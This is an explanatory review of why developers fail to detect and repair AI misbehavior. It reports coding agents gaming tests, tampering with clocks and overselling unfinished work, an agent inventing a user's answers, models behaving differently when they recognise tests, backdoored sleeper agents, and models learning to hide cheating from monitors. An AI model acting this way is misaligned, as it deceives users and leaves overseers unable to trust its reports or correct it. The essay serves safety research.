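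The two projects reached different conclusions about interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic found that these tools, along with a tool for searching the training data, were key to winning the original game. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from clever prompting, and found that interpretability tools helped mainly with models trained on documents. They took the idea for that training method from the original game, so the tools may simply have worked well there because of how its model was trained.

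These games give a rough idea of d, the chance that a developer notices a given misbehavior, but real audits could do better or worse. The investigator in AuditBench ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and had a limited budget for each run, while a developer can spend months on an audit. But the investigator knew there was something to find, whereas a real auditor who finds nothing has to decide whether to keep looking. Anthropic also warns that planted behaviors may not resemble those that arise by accident.

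### Test inputs that differ from real use

Even a test for the right behavior can mislead if its questions differ from those that users ask. Many safety tests use prompts that someone wrote by hand or chose because they had caused trouble before. Such prompts are good for finding out whether a model can fail, but not for estimating how often it will.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a simple method, tried at OpenAI, for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lies about the use of tools. The share of bad replies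 served as the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, from GPT‑5 to GPT‑5.4.

For GPT‑5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts before the release. They revised them in April 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Misbehavior | GPT‑5.2, observed | GPT‑5.4, predicted | GPT‑5.4, observed |
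|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools accurately predicted that the rate would triple. The forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking were misleading, because they predicted large improvements but both problems grew. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases, with the worst errors around ten times larger.

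The simulation predicted changes in misbehavior better than the "challenging prompts" in OpenAI's usual safety tests, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. Among the kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. For GPT‑5.4, the simulation's estimates were also closer to the real rates in six of nine categories.

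But the simulation did not clearly beat the assumption that GPT‑5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT‑5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories and no better on the overall score. Williams and colleagues rightly point out that it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. But nobody can identify those categories until after the release. For example, the simulation wrongly forecast a sharp drop in fabricated facts, and a developer would have had no way to tell that the forecast was wrong.

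Most of the largest errors seem to come from the simulation rather than from changes in what users asked. The researchers had GPT‑5.4 answer conversations from its own release and compared the results with its real replies. The model and conversations were the same but the misbehavior rates differed, so the simulation must have changed the behavior. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a technical difference in how they generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

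Tool use is harder to test. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, to read files, run programs or fetch data, and the results depend on systems that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the very damage that the test is supposed to predict, so OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. The first simulations were poor, and a model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, about the same as guessing. So far the method covers only the coding work of OpenAI's own employees, and nobody has shown that it works as well for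 agents that book travel or manage accounts.

Replaying conversations also helps find faults that nobody has thought of, because an auditor can read the new replies without a fixed list of faults to check for. The researchers found that such an audit would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT‑5.1, the model in which it first appeared. That was the only new kind of misbehavior they knew of in these releases, and it was fairly common, so the result is little evidence of how well the audit would catch subtler or rarer faults.

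People outside OpenAI can't replay its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to give outsiders a rough idea of which faults are common.

### Rare misbehavior

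A test can ask the right questions and still miss a misbehavior because it asks too few. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of its turns, and testers check n turns drawn independently from the same kind of use. The chance that they see no case at all is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a model misbehaves once per 100,000 turns on average, a test of 10,000 turns will miss the misbehavior about 90 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, the test has to be long enough to produce about three on average, which takes about 300,000 turns. A billion turns of use will produce about 10,000 cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At that volume, users could encounter all 10,000 cases within a day of launch.

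The formula holds only if testers recognize every bad reply they see. If they recognize only half, they need twice as many turns. A single odd reply is also easy to dismiss, as happened with one that mentioned a goblin. Williams and colleagues claimed that GPT‑5.4 had no new kind of misbehavior, on the assumption that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Even then, they could rule out only new kinds with a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000 or more. A fault that occurs once per 100,000 replies would appear about seven times in such a sample and could go unnoticed.

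Testers need far fewer messages to find a failure if they know which kind of message to test. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01 percent of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a model handled one in ten of these messages badly, the failure rate across all messages would be one in 100,000, and testers would need 300,000 random messages to be fairly sure of seeing a case. If they tested only messages of this kind, 30 would be enough. This is why developers still write targeted tests. But they can only target dangers they have thought of, and OpenAI was not searching for signs of distress in early 2025.

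Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to estimate the risk of a rare behavior before it has appeared. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model answers it badly, either by sampling many replies or by reading the probability off the model's own calculations. This can reveal that a query fails once in a thousand tries, which an ordinary test could miss because it records only whether a reply was good or bad.

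Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and these grow in a regular way with the size of the sample. If q is a query's elicitation probability, its score is ψ = −log(−log q), which rises with q. Let ψₙ be the score that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, the relation is close to a straight line:

log(1/n) = a·ψₙ + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend the line to forecast how bad the worst query is likely to be in a larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but a developer mostly needs to know whether the risk is near zero. Forecasts that are too low do the most harm. Across all sample sizes, 34 percent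 of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. The approach also worked for multiple-choice questions on whether a model would seek power or resist a shutdown, though a model's answers may not match what it would do.

This method extends the reach of a test, but the researchers still have to name a behavior before they can measure its probability. Their experiments covered deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but a billion real queries is a million times larger than a test of a thousand. They expect the line to continue that far but have not checked. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, so their results don't show what happens when users start doing something new. OpenAI's simulation is also limited by rarity, and can't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in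 200,000 messages.

### Models that recognize tests

This arithmetic assumes that a model misbehaves as often in tests as in use. If a model recognizes every test and behaves well in it, p, the rate of misbehavior, is zero in testing, and a million questions will reveal no more than ten. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, therefore undermines a test more than a small sample does.

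Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory tests and cut emissions during them. Ferrara calls an AI system a defeat device if some feature of its input distinguishes tests from real use, its behavior secretly changes with that feature, and the change makes its test results look better. A model that merely does badly on unfamiliar questions does not qualify, because it isn't reacting to being tested. Testers can fix an unrepresentative test by adding the missing kinds of questions, but this won't help if the model can tell that the new questions are also part of a test.

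Volkswagen installed its software on purpose, but Ferrara argues that ordinary training can teach a model to tell tests from real use and to behave differently in each, without anyone intending the deception. His definition concerns only behavior, so it covers both cases. It also covers cases where the model recognizes nothing and the company makes the switch. In April 2025, for example, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, where it briefly came second, and released a different version to the public.

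Current models can recognize many tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT‑5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. It seems to have recognized most of the tests by exam-style questions and other obvious features of their format. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, and if it does, it may not behave differently.

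For this reason the researchers also had a monitor read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In tests for scheming, which check whether a model will secretly work against its developers or users, GPT‑5.2 wrote in 26.8 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment test. The rate was 1.2 percent in tests for reward hacking and 0.018 percent in real use. The scheming rate is high largely because of one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which made up more than half of the sample and had a rate of 43.7 percent. In most of the other scheming tests the rate was below 5 percent, and in several it was zero. A test about evaluation may well prompt the model to consider whether it is being evaluated.

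Another measure was metagaming, which covers any reasoning about how someone will check or score the work. It appeared in 62 percent of the scheming transcripts and 76 percent of the reward-hacking ones, compared with 0.12 percent in real use. The monitor also rated how far this reasoning had influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. These ratings are better evidence than recognition alone that test results can misrepresent a model, but they do not show that the model was hiding misbehavior. A model may work differently when it considers what graders want, without concealing anything. A monitor can also check only the reasoning that a model writes down, so it could miss a model that recognized a test without mentioning it.

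Evaluation awareness can bias a test in either direction. A model that identifies a situation as a likely test may behave better than it would in use, so testers miss a real fault. It may also respond as if the situation were a game and do something it would not do to a real user. Evaluation awareness causes a detection failure only in the first case, though it also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked.

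Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem of models recognizing tests, because they look like real ones. GPT‑5.2 labeled 5.1 percent of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations, and mentioned tests or scoring no more often than in real use. OpenAI's simulation has this advantage even where its forecasts are poor.

Making artificial tests more realistic is harder. Anthropic gave Petri, the auditing program, access to system prompts, tools and code from real deployments. In tests for reward hacking, the share of staged transcripts that a judging model mistook for the real one rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. For tasks with very high stakes or an implausible plot, realistic prompts, tools and code did not help much, because the task itself revealed that it was a test. A developer can replace such tasks with replayed conversations only if a user has already put an earlier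 model in a similar situation.

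## Misbehavior that lasted although developers knew of it

Better tests do little to fix a misbehavior that the developer already knows about. Confident false statements, cheating by coding agents and sycophancy have each persisted through several generations of models, although developers had acknowledged all three and worked on them. The reasons vary, but a common one is that developers can often describe a fault in general without being able to identify it in individual outputs, which are what training works on.

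### Confident false statements

Researchers call confident false statements hallucinations. OpenAI warned of them on the day it launched ChatGPT, and they were still easy to produce in May 2025. That month, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek‑V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a wrong title and a wrong year for his dissertation.

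Kalai and colleagues trace such answers back to pre-training. They compare writing true statements with a seemingly easier job, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can do the second job, because it gives each statement a probability, and one can read a probability above a certain threshold as a verdict of "valid". Now test these verdicts on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. The share of wrong verdicts sets a minimum for the model's error rate when it writes freely:

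error rate ≥ 2 × (share of wrong verdicts) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually a small number after pre-training. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can only guess whether a given date is right, so about half its verdicts are wrong. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. The minimum error rate is therefore near 100 percent, because a model that names a date at random will nearly always be wrong. A related result covers facts that the text mentions only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

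All of this holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model could still avoid falsehoods by always answering "I don't know", but pre-training teaches it to imitate human text, and people don't answer every question that way.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training, which could teach the model to admit ignorance, mostly teaches it to guess, because developers tune models to do well on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models take a 100-question test and both know 60 of the answers. One admits that it doesn't know the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets ten of them right and scores 70, although it has also given 30 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit.

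Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do, and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a model with a chance p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, so the guesser in the example drops to 40 points and the honest model wins with 60. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points, and answering pays only if the model is more than 90 percent sure.

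This account of the incentive is convincing, but it's less clear how much of the problem it explains. Developers don't have to copy the scoring of public benchmarks, and they could reward admissions of ignorance in their own training. Kalai and colleagues expect that a model trained this way would still look worse on most leaderboards. If that prospect holds developers back, hallucination persists partly because of a decision failure that the whole industry shares.

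Others doubt that any remedy can be complete. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which seems to include an honest "I don't know". Even if some hallucinations are unavoidable, they could be very rare in practice.

Developers' efforts to reduce hallucinations have had uneven results. Kalai and colleagues credit human feedback and similar training with making models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Search tools also reduce hallucinations, though a model still benefits from guessing when its search finds nothing conclusive. Invented citations have become rare. But Williams and colleagues found that GPT‑5.4 fabricated facts in about 0.3 percent of its replies to real users, somewhat more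 often than GPT‑5.2. The October 2026 update to GPT‑6 Luna also increased factual errors. The 0.3 percent figure understates the risk for someone who asks about an obscure person, because it includes many messages that give a model no occasion to make up a fact.

### Cheating and overselling by coding agents

In SWE‑bench, one of the ten benchmarks, a model has to fix a bug in a real program, and the fix counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. An agent that reports it could not fix the bug scores zero, the same as one whose fix fails, so a stuck agent cannot lower its score by trying to get the tests to pass some other way.

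In June 2025 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that leading models were doing this kind of thing in its own coding tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, cite one of the tricks METR found, in which a model tampered with the function that tells the time in order to fool the scoring program. METR also tried asking a model to stop. Rogero reproduces the results:

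| Wording of the prompt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Solve the task only in ways its designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A polite request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All the rates are multiples of five, which suggests that METR ran each prompt only about twenty times. If so, the differences between the rows could easily be chance, and the safest reading is that asking made little difference. The models probably knew what the user wanted, since Rogero notes that models sometimes mention an instruction not to cheat in their written reasoning and then ignore it. He also cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, in which models wrote out a rationale in 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate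 problem-solving.

Rogero's later examples show that the problem was still common a year later. In early 2026 METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks. In June the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on another benchmark, and it judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions came from looking up a known answer. The same month, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same setup. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show whether the rate has risen or fallen since 2025.

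To stop misbehavior, the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that hosts program code, but its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. The team also penalized particular patterns of hacking during training, which reduced the problem but didn't end it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, often gives AI agents work that automated tests can't judge. His April 2026 account, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It is one expert's experience, and he says his use is unusual because he sets very large, difficult tasks and lets the agents run unattended for a long time.

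Greenblatt found that on large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly stopped early and reported it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially where the omission wouldn't be obvious. He once asked it to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they checked had changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

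Greenblatt often got a truthful answer when he asked the model directly. By Dung's test of changing the prompt, this points to misbehavior rather than a lack of ability, because the model had what it needed to write an accurate report. But Greenblatt says that for many of his examples he can't tell how much misbehavior and lack of ability each contributed. He also hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously deliberate lie.

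Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly unfinished, and he thinks this is mostly because it can work with more text at once. But he saw it cheat far more, and on some kinds of very hard tasks it cheated well over half the time. His work had changed around the time the model came out, so the comparison is rough.

Greenblatt's post inspired the research organization Transluce to look for similar conduct in ordinary use. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, Transluce had Claude Opus 5 judge 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE‑chat and some from Transluce's own work. It looked for overselling, which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the agent's own records support, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a check or review without permission. Claude was to call a case severe if the conduct was blatant or had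 serious consequences. A second model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, then argued the opposite side of every case that Claude had called severe.

Of the SWE‑chat sessions, 1.8 percent contained severe overselling and 1.9 percent severe monitor evasion. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned product, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up a decision for each one and recorded these as the user's own choices. The user noticed and asked where the answers had come from.

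Transluce's rate of 2 percent is far below what Greenblatt describes, but the two accounts are compatible because Transluce counted only severe cases in everyday work, while Greenblatt gives agents tasks near the limit of their abilities. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion came from a single user, whose projects had explicit review rules that an agent could break, so the rate could be quite different in another collection. The study estimates the rate for 2026 but doesn't show how it has changed over time.

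### Sycophancy after GPT‑5

Developers had known about sycophancy since at least 2022. When OpenAI released GPT‑5 in August 2025, it reported changes designed to make the model less sycophantic. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, contrast this with GPT‑5's results on the ELEPHANT benchmark, where the model was still substantially sycophantic. ELEPHANT consists of open-ended requests for advice, often about conflicts with other people. It compares a model's answers with people's answers and measures whether the model validates the user, avoids direct criticism, accepts a questionable account of the situation, or approves of conduct that most people would consider wrong.

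OpenAI's report and the benchmark result can both be right, because the term "sycophancy" covers several behaviors. Another benchmark, SycEval, tests whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on the subject and sorted them by what the model defers to and how openly it does so. A paper can count in more than one column or row:

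| | Factual claims | Opinions and values | The user's abilities or character | The user's feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, such as agreement or praise | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit, such as framing, omission or tone | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Researchers have mostly studied the form of misbehavior that is easiest to grade, in which a model gives up a correct answer. Only one paper examined whether models lower their standards, without saying so, for a user who seems less able. A developer that relies on the existing tests can therefore reduce the first problem without learning anything about the second.

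Better tests for the implicit forms of sycophancy would also need agreement on what counts as a failure. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. Most recognized flattery and unearned praise as sycophantic, but the experts were divided over softening feedback and avoiding criticism, which tactful teachers also do.

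Developers have reduced some forms of sycophancy since GPT‑5, but not all. Of the forms that Queen and Zou retested, some had faded by 2026 but at least one had grown stronger. In October 2026, OpenAI was still adjusting ChatGPT's free model to flatter less. The separate measures of sycophancy don't give a single figure for how far it has fallen.

### Why the repairs fell short

Some of these repairs failed because developers had no reliable way to score the behavior they wanted. Greenblatt guesses that Claude learned to oversell its work during reinforcement learning on tasks whose results were hard to check, where silently skipping a difficult part scored better than trying it and visibly failing. In his experience, having a second AI review the work helps only partly, because the reviewers often accepted the first model's flattering write-up. They were more likely to catch cheating if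 he told them what kind to look for. Kalai and colleagues mention a similar weakness in benchmarks graded by a language model, which may occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

Other fixes had to overcome a reward for the behavior they were meant to remove. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out, and a reward model trained on their rankings will learn the same preference. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic. By contrast, Kalai and colleagues note that a single test is enough to deal with a model's habit of starting replies with "Certainly", because hardly any other score depends on the word. A test for hallucination has to outweigh all the other tests that reward a good guess.

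A repair can also work but have too many drawbacks. Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to be thorough, but it often did not follow the instruction. He then gave it a checklist to complete before stopping and had another copy of the model review the result. When the reviewer found something missing, the first model would cite nonexistent time constraints. He next required it to type a statement that it had completed everything before it could exit, but it sometimes typed the statement when it had not. His final setup mostly fixed the problem but made the work slower and more bloated. With Opus 4.6, the most thorough version of the checklist did more harm than good. Greenblatt could only change the instructions and the surrounding software, so his experience shows the drawbacks of managing the fault as a user. Anthropic can retrain the model, which may have quite different drawbacks.

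Finally, a repair may remove one form of a fault and leave the rest, as probably happened with GPT‑5. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise are separate inside a model, so researchers can increase or decrease one without changing the other. If so, there is no particular reason to expect training against one to affect the other.

### Why training has to spot the instance

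Reinforcement learning uses scores for individual outputs, so developers who know that a model sometimes invents birthdays can use it to correct the fault only if replies with an invented birthday score lower than replies without one. If the grader can't tell them apart, both kinds score the same on average and the scores provide no signal for correcting the fault. If the grader scores inventions higher than an honest "I don't know", training makes the fault worse.

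A developer who knows about a kind of misbehavior but can't spot its instances will usually fail to train it out. In the earlier formula, 1 − d·a·r, this lowers r, the chance that a repair succeeds, rather than d, the chance of noticing the fault. But spotting instances is also a form of detection, so many control failures are failures to detect individual instances. Fixing them may take better graders rather than better training methods.

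The three cases mostly fit this. The false statements that became rarer are ones that people can easily recognize. A rater will probably recognize a common conspiracy theory, and anyone can look up whether a citation exists. Invented details about obscure people are harder to check and have lasted. With sycophancy, a grader with an answer key can see when a model drops a correct answer, but even experts disagree about which softened criticisms count as sycophancy. With coding agents, Transluce found that omissions were harder to catch than active misconduct, because the judge had to check the entire transcript for something that wasn't there. Transluce decided not to measure laziness for similar reasons, and the skipped work that Greenblatt complains about most consists largely of such omissions.

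Another possible explanation for the pattern is that developers worked harder on faults that are easy to spot, because those faults embarrass a company more. Public evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations, since companies rarely reveal how much effort they put into fixing each fault.

A developer can sometimes remove the cause of a misbehavior instead of spotting each instance, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins to one reward and dropped it. The penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose is a partial shortcut of the same sort. The grader needs an answer key for the training questions, but after that the model must judge for itself how sure it is on questions for which nobody has a key. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models can judge this reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs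 at Scale* holds that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. If the model's estimate is poor, the penalty will still discourage guessing, but it will also suppress some correct answers and let some false ones through.

### Impossible tasks, where cheating is easy to spot

Cheating can persist even where it is easy to detect. Zhong and colleagues took 349 tasks from SWE‑bench and 103 shorter programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and altered the automated tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. If a function was supposed to return 4, for example, the altered test might require 5. The researchers told the models to follow the written instructions, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test.

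OpenAI's GPT‑5 cheated on 76 percent of the SWE‑bench tasks in which the researchers had changed one expected value, and on 54 percent of those with an added contradictory test. In one case it created an object that counted as equal to any text, so that two incompatible tests both passed. On LiveCodeBench problems with one changed value, it cheated only 2.9 percent of the time. These results are from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, Greenblatt cites a rate of about 20 percent on impossible tasks, even with clear instructions not to cheat. Earlier models had a similar rate, and he guesses that Anthropic had been trying to lower it. The 20 percent figure comes from a different set of tasks, so it does not show that cheating has declined since GPT‑5.

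This doesn't contradict the argument about instances, because the cheating is obvious only to the people who altered the tests. In ordinary training, a developer doesn't know which of its many tasks have faulty tests, so it needs a monitor that can recognize cheating from the work itself. Zhong and colleagues tried Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as monitors. The models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems, but on the larger SWE‑bench tasks Sonnet 4 caught only 42 to 50 percent, and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent.

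How much this matters depends on the penalty. Suppose a passing solution earns one point, an honest failure earns none, and a cheat that the monitor catches costs P points. If the monitor catches a share s of all cheating, an attempt to cheat earns on average

(1 − s) − s·P

points, so cheating stops paying once P is greater than (1 − s)/s. With a monitor that catches 89 percent, a penalty of an eighth of a point is enough. With one that catches 42 percent, it takes about 1.4 points. It might seem that a developer could make up for a weak monitor with a harsh penalty, but a monitor also flags some honest work, and a harsh penalty would punish that too.

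A monitor's misses aren't random either. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a program stop relying on an outdated setting, but the altered test required the outdated value. The model wrote code that favored the old setting and justified this as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation. For this sort of cheating, s is close to zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter it.

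A developer with weak monitors could still detect cheating by including impossible tasks in training, since any pass on such a task must be a cheat. If Anthropic did this before releasing Mythos Preview, the 20 percent rate would be good evidence that detecting cheating isn't enough to stop it. Greenblatt's guess doesn't establish that it did. But the other experiments by Zhong and colleagues also suggest that detection isn't the only factor.

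The researchers tried four prompts on LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. The two loosest told the model not to modify the tests, and GPT‑5 and o3 both still cheated more than 85 percent of the time. The strictest also told the model to stop and point out the flaw, which cut GPT‑5's cheating rate to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent. METR's prompts had asked for good conduct without telling the model what to do if it got stuck, which may be why they achieved so little. On the SWE‑bench tasks, the strict prompt alone lowered GPT‑5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent. When the researchers also let the model end the task by asking for human help, the rate fell to 9 percent.

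In Kalai and colleagues' example, a model guesses because it gets no credit for saying "I don't know". A coding agent that must keep submitting solutions is in much the same position. Letting it ask for help, its equivalent of "I don't know", reduced cheating without any better detection and only slightly lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Other measures had larger drawbacks. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but made models worse at solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but did not stop them from writing code that recognized a test and returned the expected result.

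GPT‑5 cheated on these tasks largely because of the pressure to pass, so graders that spotted every cheat would have solved only part of the problem. The option to ask for help reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in GPT‑5, and Claude Opus 4.1 still cheated on many of the tasks.

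## When a repair hides the misbehavior instead of removing it

Most of the failed repairs described so far were easy to recognize as failures. Users kept finding invented facts, and testers kept catching coding agents that cheated. But a repair can also make a misbehavior disappear from every test the developer runs while it continues elsewhere. The developer then believes the fault is fixed and stops working on it, so a failure to control the misbehavior becomes a failure to detect it.

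### How training can reward hiding a fault

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening in a very small language model trained to answer simple questions, such as what color a banana is. For questions about color, the researchers deliberately flawed the reward to give the model a bonus for using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". Their monitor flagged three of these words but missed "indeed". Without a penalty, the model learned to use both "indeed" and "actually" often. When the researchers penalized flagged answers, it consistently used "indeed", so a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the padding was gone.

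The model needed no intention to deceive, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and answers with "indeed" still scored higher than plain ones. A model that misbehaves only where nobody checks will pass the check, just like a model that never misbehaves, and it will score higher overall if the misbehavior also earns reward.

The earlier calculation about cheating agents used a single value of s, the share of cheating that the monitor catches, but s differs between kinds of cheating. Even if the penalty is nine times the reward for passing, any kind that the monitor catches less than a tenth of the time still increases the model's expected reward. If the model finds such a cheat during training, the penalty on the other kinds makes this one more rewarding relative to them.

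A misbehavior can also persist in situations the repair didn't cover. If a developer trains against a fault only in casual chats, the model may learn to avoid the fault everywhere or only in casual chats, since the training examples fit both equally well. The developer can't find out which it learned by testing only in casual chats.

### Sleeper Agents

In the best-known early experiment on this problem, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared and then do something harmful. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that changes its behavior when the system prompt mentions a certain year. Such a model passes a standard safety test if the test leaves out the trigger.

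Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behavior with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model not to misbehave in response. Under some conditions the behavior survived all three. As *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes the result, adversarial training may have taught the models to recognize their triggers better instead of removing the behavior.

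These models misbehaved because researchers had trained them to. The experiment tested whether standard repairs would remove an existing hidden behavior, but did not estimate how often ordinary training produces one. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) makes this objection to using demonstrations to train in a behavior at all. The later experiments come closer to ordinary training, to varying degrees.

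### Penalties that made cheating harder to see

In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. The model often wrote its plan to cheat in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it. When the researchers penalized such reasoning to stop the cheating, the model kept cheating but no longer stated its plan. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites this result as evidence that such penalties can make the reasoning misleading without suppressing the cheating.

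This outcome is worse than an ordinary failed repair. Before the penalty, the developer knew that the model cheated and could often identify individual cases by reading its reasoning. Afterwards the model kept cheating, but the developer's best way of detecting it no longer worked.

The same thing can happen when the monitor sees only the finished output. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3‑4B, a small open model, on coding problems, medical advice and short biographies, and it learned to cheat in all three settings without being prompted to. They ran most of their tests in the coding setting, with ten runs for each version, and penalized whatever a monitor flagged. In most runs the model still cheated by the end, because it learned to make its cheating look acceptable to the monitor.

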